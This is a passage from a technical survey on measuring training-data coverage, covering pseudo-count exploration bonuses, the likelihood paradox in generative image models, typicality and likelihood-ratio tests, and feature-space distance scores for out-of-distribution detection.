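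Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, found that generalization can inflate pseudo-counts. Suppose a model gives all 100 positions in a room equal probability, and 900 of its 1,000 observations come from that room. Each position then has a probability of 0.009. After one more visit to a position, the model divides the increase in the room's probability among all 100 positions, so the probability of the visited position rises by only about one part in 9,000. The formula gives that position a pseudo-count of 8,928, although the model has only 1,000 observations in total and an average of nine for each position in the room.

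The error arises because the formula assumes that a visit adds one to the total, while this model in effect adds one to each of the 100 positions. The paper's corrected formula accounts for this and returns 900, the count for the whole room, but it requires two density-model updates per step. Without a correction, the bonus can shrink too soon. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.001 and a one-in-10,000 chance of 100. The gamble's average reward is ten times as large, but inflated counts can make the agent give up on it before ever receiving the 100.

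### Evidence from Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues first checked their pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their density model, CTS (context tree switching), predicts each pixel of a small grey image from its neighbours. The agent alternated between waiting and walking up the screen, switching every 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings.

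However, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which were 1,285 for the far side and about 140,000 for the starting position, and the ratio between the two was also wrong. Adjusting the multiplier on an exploration bonus can compensate if every count is too low by the same factor, but it cannot correct the ratio between two states' counts. A confidence interval calculated from such a pseudo-count would have no guarantee.

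They then tested the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and return to open a door. They trained one agent with a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) and one without, and averaged the scores over five runs. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had reached 15 rooms and the other had reached two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one of its runs consistently scored 6,600. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

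The learning algorithm mattered too. In the paper's comparison across 60 games, a different algorithm, A3C, averaged only 142.5 points in Montezuma's Revenge with a pseudo-count bonus. The bonus did reduce from 15 to 10 the number of games in which A3C failed to score at least 50% more than random play.

Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from those before it. The agent reached a higher maximum score with PixelCNN than with CTS in 52 of 57 games, but it did worse in Montezuma's Revenge, with 2,514 points against 3,706. In the hardest games with rare rewards, the bonus helped little unless the agent also learned from the total reward of each episode.

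PixelCNN does not fully meet the conditions for a pseudo-count. It trains best at a constant learning rate, so its prediction gains do not shrink as they should, and an update sometimes lowers the probability of the state the agent has just seen. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore multiply the gain by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of updates so far, and set negative gains to zero.

With these changes, the pseudo-count depends on when a state appears as well as how often. A prediction gain of 1 gives a pseudo-count of about 1,000 after 10,000 updates, and about 10,000 after a million. If an update lowers a state's probability, the gain becomes zero and the pseudo-count infinite, so the agent gets no bonus for that state even if it is new.

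In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether the gains extended to other Atari games. They added different bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames per game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the CTS, PixelCNN and random network distillation (RND) bonuses all averaged close to 5,000 points over five runs, far more than ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

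The advantage largely disappeared in other games. In six that researchers had classified as hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, and in Gravitar they did clearly worse. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt about as much in others. CTS counts reduced the score in most of the easy games in one test set. Neither choosing the settings on five different games nor training for a billion frames on the hard games changed the overall result. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in Montezuma's Revenge came from better agents rather than better bonuses.

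Game scores are only an indirect test of a count, because an agent can fail even when its count correctly identifies something new. When Martin and colleagues set the bonus too high in Freeway, their agent stood still and collected bonuses for new patterns of traffic. It scored 0, compared with 29.9 for an agent without a bonus. The patterns were new but irrelevant to crossing the road. With a smaller bonus, the agent scored higher than the one without a bonus.

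### Counting visits with random labels

Some later methods do without the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) uses a list of how often the agent expects to visit each state after the current one, with later visits given less weight. While the agent is still learning this list, the overall magnitude of its values reflects how often the agent has visited the current state. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that such counts have done worse than those from PixelCNN on tasks that require long sequences of exploratory actions.

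The Coin Flip Network of Lobel and colleagues turns counting into a prediction task. Each time the agent visits a state, the method generates d random labels, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and stores them with the state. A neural network learns to predict the labels from the state by minimizing the squared error. Because the labels vary randomly between visits, the network minimizes this error by outputting their average for each state.

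The size of that average indicates the count. After one visit, every average is +1 or −1, but after many visits the positive and negative labels mostly cancel and the averages are close to zero. The expected square of an average of n random labels is exactly 1/n, so the method estimates 1/n by averaging the squares of the network's d outputs. The bonus is the square root of that estimate.

The table shows an example with three visits to one state and d = 4.

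| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Second visit | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third visit | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Square of the average | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |

The squares add up to 4/3, and dividing by 4 gives 1/3, which happens to be the exact inverse of the true count. The bonus is √(1/3), or about 0.58. If no column had contained three equal labels, the estimate would have been 1/9, implying a count of nine. Using more labels per visit reduces this error. With d = 20, the number Lobel and colleagues use, the estimate for three visits has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

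The method needs no normalized probabilities. The network can train on the same stored visit many times because that visit's labels stay the same. The method also extends counts to similar states. If the network is linear, the expected estimate for a state s is sᵀ(SᵀS)⁻¹s, where the rows of S are the visited states. This is the squared standard error of a linear fit with σ = 1, so in the tabular case it is again 1/n.

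### Tests against true counts

Lobel and colleagues compared the bonuses with true counts in a 42-by-42 grid, shown to the networks as an 84-by-84-pixel image. After 100,000 steps, the Coin Flip Network's bonuses were close to the correct values. PixelCNN's were on the wrong scale, and it gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, for which the correct bonuses are 1 and 0.2. RND's bonuses followed the true ones better than PixelCNN's but varied much more than the Coin Flip Network's. They also fell too fast at high counts.

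Each method's bonus influences where the agent goes, which could make a comparison unfair. Lobel and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on a simulated taxi, in which they collected all the data with random actions. The Coin Flip Network was again the most accurate, both on a small grid where the taxi reached about 900 distinct states and on a larger one where it reached about 6,500.

Better counts did not always lead to better exploration. In the 42-by-42 grid, agents using the Coin Flip Network did about as well as agents using RND, and in Montezuma's Revenge both did about as well as agents using PixelCNN. The Coin Flip Network had a clearer advantage over RND when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. It also did better than RND on six of nine tasks with a simulated robot arm, and equally well on one.

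The network can count only the visits still in its stored data. If the storage is too small, visits to common states drop out and those states appear new again. For Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues stored up to 20 million visits and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments. Later work, including *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), applies coin-flip counts to the internal states of language models.

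### When an unfamiliar state gets a high count

Lobel and colleagues point out a serious weakness in the basic method. If a state is very different from everything in the training data, the network's output, and therefore the bonus, tends to be close to zero, as if the agent had visited the state a huge number of times.

This happens because the network can output zero for two reasons. The labels average to zero after a very large number of visits, but a network with no relevant information may also naturally output zero. The simplest example is a linear network with a separate weight for each state. The weight for an unvisited state receives no training, so if it starts at zero, it stays there. The estimate of 1/n is then zero, which implies an infinite count.

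An agent that relies on this bonus has no incentive to visit the states where it has the least data. The error is more dangerous in a pessimistic method, because the penalty would disappear for the actions with the least data.

To prevent this, Lobel and colleagues add the output of a second network, which has random weights and never trains:

$$f(s)=\hat f(s)+f_{\text{prior}}(s).$$

They scale this *random prior* so that the average square of each of its outputs is 1 over the states the agent has visited. On those states, the trainable network f̂ learns to cancel the prior and add the average label, so the sum still gives the correct count. On a new state, if f̂ outputs roughly zero, only the prior remains, so the estimate of 1/n is about 1 and the state starts with a pseudo-count of 1.

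The fix assumes that f̂ outputs roughly zero on the new state. But f̂ has learned to cancel the prior on every state in its training data, and may partly cancel the prior on the new state too. The fix also assumes that the prior's outputs are about as large on the new state as on the visited ones, since the scaling uses only visited states. A nearly black image, for example, might produce much smaller outputs. If either effect leaves the combined output at a tenth of its intended size, the estimate of 1/n is 0.01, and a state the agent has never seen has a pseudo-count of 100.

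Lobel and colleagues tested the prior separately by setting all the labels to zero. Many states visited once received a high bonus, as intended, and states with more visits received almost none. But other states visited once also received low bonuses, probably because the network had already trained on them. With the random labels restored, the prior made the bonuses more accurate, especially for states with few visits. These tests measured the error only on states the agent had visited, so they don't show how well the prior works on states far from all the training data.

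## Probability density as a measure of coverage

A pseudo-count depends on how much a density model's output changes after one more training step. A simpler measure of coverage is the output itself. If N training examples come from a distribution with density p, a small region of volume V around an input x contains about N·p(x)·V of them on average, so a low density should mean that few examples lie nearby. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that developers fit a density model to the training inputs and have the system decline to answer for inputs whose density falls below a threshold. A photograph with no skin in it should have a very low density, and the clinic could set it aside before the lesion classifier produced a diagnosis.

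### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the proposal on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a network that computes an invertible function f, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training makes these lists resemble samples from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

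$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

The table gives results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

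| Training data | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the average difference from SVHN is about 3,300 bits, so the density is about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high for SVHN images. Images of a single colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect did not occur in the other direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

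Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from random codes. The pattern appeared throughout Glow's training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed it.

This failure does not require a deep network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10. When they used low likelihood to identify unfamiliar images, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.02, far worse than guessing. A more elaborate version of PixelCNN scored 0.16.

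### High density where samples almost never fall

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how a point can have a high density and no coverage. Each sample is a list of 1,000 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The density depends only on the distance r from the origin:

$$\ln p(x)=-\tfrac{1000}{2}\ln(2\pi)-\tfrac{r^2}{2}.$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the origin. But each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance from the origin averages 1,000, and samples lie near a radius of √1000, or about 31.6. At that radius the log density is 500 nats (natural-log units) lower than at the origin, so the density is lower by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. Even so, nearly every sample lies in a thin shell between radii 29.5 and 33.7, called the *typical set*.

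The reason is that volume shrinks faster than density rises. Halving the radius from 31.6 raises the density by a factor of e³⁷⁵ but shrinks the enclosed volume by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁶⁹³. The chance that a sample falls within the smaller radius is below 10⁻¹³⁸. A billion training examples would almost certainly all fall outside it, although every point inside has a higher density than any of the examples.

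Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that the same thing happens with images. They point out that the CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like house numbers, and that a model of Fashion-MNIST never generates an all-black image, although that image had the highest density of any input they tested.

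At 2.389 bits per dimension, the CIFAR-10 model assigns each house-number image a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁴⁰. Even if there were 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible house-number images, the model would generate one only about once in 2³⁴⁰ attempts. An individual CIFAR-10 photograph is far less probable, at about 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁴⁰, but there are vastly more images of that kind, so the model generates them far more often.

### Competing explanations

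Typicality explains how a model can assign high density to images of house numbers and never generate them. Other explanations address why house numbers in particular receive high density.

One is that they are simpler. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the average log-likelihood that a model P_θ gives to images from a source Q:

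$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q).$$

The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the source and the model, and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied the source's images are. An unfamiliar source can therefore score higher than the training data if its entropy is low enough to outweigh the mismatch. Suppose the model perfectly describes the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, and the unfamiliar source is a Gaussian with half the standard deviation. The mismatch lowers the unfamiliar source's average score by 318 nats, but its lower entropy raises the score by 693 nats, so its samples score 375 nats higher on average than the training data.

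Real images show a milder version of this. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's average pixel values are close to CIFAR-10's, but its pixel variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Their approximation of the likelihood gap, for a version of Glow with a constant volume term, predicted a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. Lowering the contrast of images, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood. The explanation accounts for the one-way pattern and the result with the plain Gaussian, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of the image collections, which are hard to estimate in high dimensions.

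Another explanation is that likelihood depends mostly on local detail, such as smooth patches and edges, which all photographs share. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) compared a full PixelCNN with one that could predict a pixel only from neighbours up to three pixels away. On familiar images (CIFAR-10), the full model used 3.12 bits per dimension and the local one 3.25. On unfamiliar images (SVHN), both used 2.13. Access to the rest of the image therefore made a difference of at most 0.13 bits per dimension, while the two collections differed by about one bit, so the part of the likelihood that could identify a horse or a truck is too small to decide which collection ranks higher.

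Kirichenko and colleagues trace a similar problem to the architecture of normalizing flows. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, the architecture favours correlations between nearby pixels over the content of the image. This may well make the problem worse in flows, but it cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN, VAEs and a plain Gaussian have the same problem.

The choice of prior, the simple distribution p_Z from which a flow or VAE starts, also affects where the model places density. A flow is a continuous invertible function, so it cannot split a single Gaussian into two separate clusters and has to leave some density in the gap between them. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) demonstrated this in two dimensions. With a Gaussian prior, a flow trained on two clusters assigned an average log-likelihood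 of −3.25 to its training distribution and −4.87 to a group of points away from both clusters. With a two-part prior, the average for those points fell to −40.11.

When Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST images of trousers and sneakers, a two-part prior lowered its average log-likelihood for MNIST digits from −1,372 to −2,680, which ranked the digits below the clothing. Even a single CIFAR-10 class was too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi had to train on small clusters of similar photographs from two classes. The prior still had only a limited effect on Glow.

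The density model may also be wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at a point that is highly unusual under the true distribution. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) adds that many different density models fit the same training data, so a single model's likelihood leaves out the model's epistemic uncertainty.

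Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider poor fit the most likely cause. If the process that produced CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and any higher value would be an error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question the premise, because even slight Gaussian noise in either collection would make the two supports overlap. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the true distribution of photographs, which no one can determine from a finite collection.

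Finally, images may have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Suppose a model describes data in 20 dimensions, and in 99% of its samples, ten coordinates vary over a range of 1 and the other ten over a range of 0.01. In the remaining 1%, only five vary over the wide range and 15 over the narrow one. Each narrow range multiplies the density by 100, so the rare samples have about 100 million times the density of the common ones, even after accounting for their rarity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem mention some evidence that dimension matters, which is that flows confined to a lower-dimensional surface and trained on Fashion-MNIST correctly gave MNIST a lower likelihood.

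These explanations are compatible, and several describe the same fact in different terms. Simple images have low entropy, tend to vary in fewer ways, and contain smooth patches that are easy to predict from their neighbours.

### A change of coordinates reorders densities

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument applies even to a model with no error. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to describe the input.

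Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, and the density of edge length ℓ is ℓ/4. The largest cubes then have three times the density of the smallest. If we record the volume v = ℓ³ instead, we convert the density by dividing by the derivative 3ℓ², which gives 1/(12ℓ).

| | Density by edge length | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest cube: 1 cm, 1 cm³ | 0.25 | 0.083 |
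| Largest cube: 3 cm, 27 cm³ | 0.75 | 0.028 |

When cubes are measured by volume, the smallest have three times the probability density of the largest. A detector that flags low densities would flag small cubes in one factory database and large cubes in the other, although the cubes are the same and both densities are exactly right.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density equals the score. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. One such change makes the density constant, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish one input from another.

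Mapping the data to a standard distribution does not make density a reliable measure of coverage either. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. A normalizing flow that maps its training images to perfect Gaussian noise could therefore still place a particular anomalous image anywhere in that noise.

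Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody chooses coordinates to defeat a detector, but pixel values already reflect choices about sensors, contrast processing and downsampling that had nothing to do with detecting anomalies. Their argument rules out a general guarantee that better density estimation will lead to better detection, though it doesn't predict that images of house numbers will receive higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs in pixel coordinates.

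The probability of a region does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but someone has to choose the regions, just as someone has to choose which cells of a table to merge. The ratio of two densities at the same point does not depend on the coordinates either, because the conversion factor cancels. The prediction gain used for pseudo-counts is the logarithm of such a ratio.

### Typicality tests

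A typicality test rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues compute

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training data. They repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out familiar data to see how large this difference normally gets, and reject a new batch if its difference is greater than in about 99% of those draws. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the test correctly rejects the origin, which is 500 nats from the average when the standard deviation is only about 22.

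With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images, all SVHN batches of ten, and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Averaging over a batch makes a small shift in likelihood easier to detect. With Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the test rejected only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two images and 74% of batches of 25.

The test fails when the two kinds of image have similar likelihoods. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave almost the same likelihoods to faces and to CIFAR-10 photographs, so no batch size would reliably separate them. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, the test rejected 99% of batches of two with a VAE but only 1% of batches of 25 with PixelCNN.

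Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on which property one measures. In 1,000 dimensions, the point (1, 1, …, 1) lies at a radius of √1000, so it passes a typicality test based on radius. Yet its coordinates average 1, while the average for a sample from the standard Gaussian is within about 0.1 of zero. The origin has a typical average but not a typical radius. Whoever runs the test has to choose which properties to measure, based on the kinds of anomaly they expect.

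A clinic also usually has to decide about one photograph at a time. Wang and colleagues tested single images with a PixelCNN model and reported the results as AUROCs.

| Training data, OOD data | Low likelihood | Typicality | Compressor ratio | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
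| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Typicality avoids the worst failures of low likelihood, but two of its six results are below 0.7. It also does worse than low likelihood at detecting CelebA after training on CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images do have lower likelihoods.

Wang and colleagues proposed the white-noise test, which subtracts the model's prediction from each pixel and checks whether the remaining errors correlate with one another. On familiar images, they should be uncorrelated. A version that uses only a linear model scored 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is useful in practice, but it shows that simple pixel correlations are enough to distinguish the two datasets. A high score on such a pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a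 skin condition missing from the training set.

### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second, more general model r, and flags inputs for which log p(x) − log r(x) is low. When Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem average this over a source Q, the entropy of Q cancels and only the two mismatches remain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

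Simple images thus lose their automatic advantage, and the result no longer depends on the coordinates.

Researchers have built the second model in several ways. Ren and colleagues train it on randomly perturbed copies of the training images, so that it learns the background but not the content. Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor such as PNG and take the size of the compressed file as a measure of the image's complexity. Under Glow, SVHN has an advantage of about 3,300 bits over CIFAR-10, so this correction reverses the ranking if compressed SVHN images are, on average, more than 3,300 bits smaller than compressed CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues use their local PixelCNN as the second model, so the ratio leaves the contribution of larger structures. In their tests, the ratio gave CIFAR-10 a higher average score than SVHN, and Fashion-MNIST a higher one than MNIST.

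In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the compressor ratio raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.16 to 0.86 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.15 to 1.00 for one trained on CelebA. But it scored 0.39 for a model trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10. It also scored 0.39 with one of their VAEs for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where low likelihood alone scored 0.64.

By the identity above, a ratio fails when the general model describes an unfamiliar source even worse than the specific model does, because the source then gets a high score. The general model is in effect a guess about what anomalies look like, and a poor guess can be worse than using no general model. Zhang and colleagues' version is also limited because the local model approaches the full model as it is given more of the image, so the ratio approaches 1 for every input.

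Another approach uses several density models and penalizes inputs on which their likelihoods disagree. Choi and colleagues reported good results with one such score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce them.

### Better density models that detect less

Li and colleagues argue that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs requires p(OOD | x), the probability that an input x came from a different source. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), so p(x) alone does not determine it.

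In their simplest example, familiar inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean far below 0 flags the largest values, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. The wrong model does better because the OOD inputs tend to be larger than the familiar ones, and it would do very badly if the OOD mean were −2.

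They found the same conflict in larger models. When they fitted a density to a classifier's features, detection of unfamiliar ImageNet classes improved steadily as they made the fit worse. They also trained normalizing flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested how well the flows detected CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, higher likelihoods on faces came with a lower AUROC.

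Li and colleagues then tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its error at this task gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. The error worked fairly well for detecting unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. Its low error correctly showed that it could remove noise from these images, but not whether its training data included them.

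A density can also be too detailed to help detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign any particular dog about 1/100 of the probability it assigns any particular cat. These probabilities are accurate, but they don't help detect animals that are neither. The model would need to merge the breeds first, and how to merge them depends on what the user counts as different.

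Work from 2026 looks for more informative measurements inside the density model. *The Signal in the Noise* uses a continuous normalizing flow to convert inputs back into noise and tests whether the result fits the noise distribution. Such a test can examine individual coordinates as well as the radius, so it could reject the point (1, 1, …, 1). *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* criticizes earlier repairs for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method works with batches and keeps the likelihood at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that combines many simple distributions into a complex one. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* returns to the entropy explanation.

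These approaches may well detect more kinds of difference, but they still need assumptions about p(x | OOD). Le Lan and Dinh's result about exchanging two points still applies to tests in noise space. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, an earlier test of this kind, which checks only the radius of the noise, detected 19% of batches of ten SVHN images, while the typicality test detected all of them.

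### What a density is still good for

Density models remain useful when the task depends on likelihood. The clearest case is lossless compression. An image to which a model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so high likelihoods for unfamiliar images are an advantage. The compressor that Zhang and colleagues built from their local model produced considerably smaller files than PNG, including for kinds of images the model had not been trained on.

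A density can also help monitor a stream of inputs. If a clinic replaces its camera, the average likelihood of the next few hundred photographs may shift clearly even when no single photograph stands out. However, an unchanged average would not show that the photographs were still of the same kind, as the CelebA and CIFAR-10 example shows.

When the clinic knows the alternative is the new camera and has enough photographs from both cameras, it can do better by fitting a density to each set and using the ratio to judge which camera took a given photograph. If both densities are accurate, no other test catches more of the new camera's photographs at the same false alarm rate. But a photograph from a third camera could get any ratio.

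## Distance from the training data in feature space

Any coverage measure that compares raw inputs often fails to distinguish important differences from trivial ones. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts by one stripe, every pixel changes but a person sees the same pattern. In text, "doctor" and "physician" mean nearly the same but share few letters. Many methods therefore compare inputs by their *features*, the numbers that a layer of a trained network computes from them. Most use the last layer before the class scores, which has 1,024 features in one widely used image classifier. Training has already made these features sensitive to some differences and not others, so two photographs of the same skin condition in different light should have similar features, even if few of their pixels match.

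### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance

Write φ(x) for the list of features of an input x, and μ_c for the average features of the training examples in class c. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

$$d_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, pooled over all classes. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 within a class. A difference of 5 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the score, and the same difference in the second adds 25.

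The Mahalanobis score models each class as a Gaussian with the same shape, so it is a density model of features instead of pixels. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the features of many strong classifiers violate this assumption, because the feature vectors vary in length far more than they would in a Gaussian. Images with short feature vectors got low distances whether they were familiar or not. Black or single-colour images often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. With one classifier, the score wrongly rated at least 10% of the images as familiar for 14 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image.

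Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before any other calculation. That classifier then passed all 17 tests. With another classifier, the share of NINCO images that were accepted fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. NINCO is a hand-checked collection of images of objects outside the training classes.

Nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the distance to the k-th closest training example:

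$$d_k(x)=\lVert\hat\varphi(x)-\hat\varphi(x_{(k)})\rVert.$$

Here φ̂ is the feature vector scaled to length 1, and x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest example. This score measures how large a region must be to contain k examples, rather than counting the examples in a fixed region. It requires storing training features, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the class averages and one matrix.

### Extending a count to directions

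The elliptical score comes closer to an actual count:

$$u(x)=\varphi(x)^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\varphi(x).$$

The sum runs over the N training examples, and λ is a small positive constant that makes the matrix invertible. With λ = 0, this is the squared standard error of a linear fit with σ = 1. In a table, it equals 1/n, where n is the cell's count.

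A positive λ changes this only slightly. The features of a table are *one-hot*, meaning 1 for the input's own cell and 0 for all others, so the sum is a diagonal matrix of counts. Adding λI turns a count of n into n + λ, and the score is the inverse of the entry for the input's cell:

$$u(x)=\frac{1}{n+\lambda}.$$

With other features, the score measures how much data lies along the input's direction in feature space, so 1/u acts as a count for inputs that never repeat. For example, the hospital has 50 records of adults on a full dose and 50 of children on a half dose. Each patient's features are a constant 1, age (−1 for adults, +1 for children) and dose (−1 for half, +1 for full), and λ is 1.

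| Patient | Records | 1/u | 1/u after adding 50 adults on a half dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, full dose | 50 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Child, full dose | 0 | 0.5 | 17 |

The density model that treated age and dose as independent gave both patients a pseudo-count of 37. The elliptical score correctly separates them, because age and dose always change together in the original records. Once the hospital adds adults on a half dose, a linear model can estimate the effects of age and dose separately and add them, so the score for a child on a full dose corresponds to 17 records. That count is reasonable if the effects add, but it could be dangerous if the full dose is toxic only to children.

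The elliptical score also depends on the amount of data. If a training set doubles in size without changing in composition, the elliptical score roughly halves. The Mahalanobis score stays the same because it measures how unusual an input is compared with the data, regardless of how much data there is. Reinforcement learning methods, including some for language models, use the elliptical score as an exploration bonus.

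The elliptical score also overstates coverage for inputs with short feature vectors. The score grows with the square of the vector's length, so shrinking an input's features to a tenth of their size makes it appear to have 100 times as much data.

### Neuron activation coverage

Software testers record which lines of a program their tests have run, since a line that has never run may hide a bug. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, apply this idea to the neurons of a trained classifier. They first calculate a state between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

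$$\hat z=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\alpha\, z\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}\right).$$

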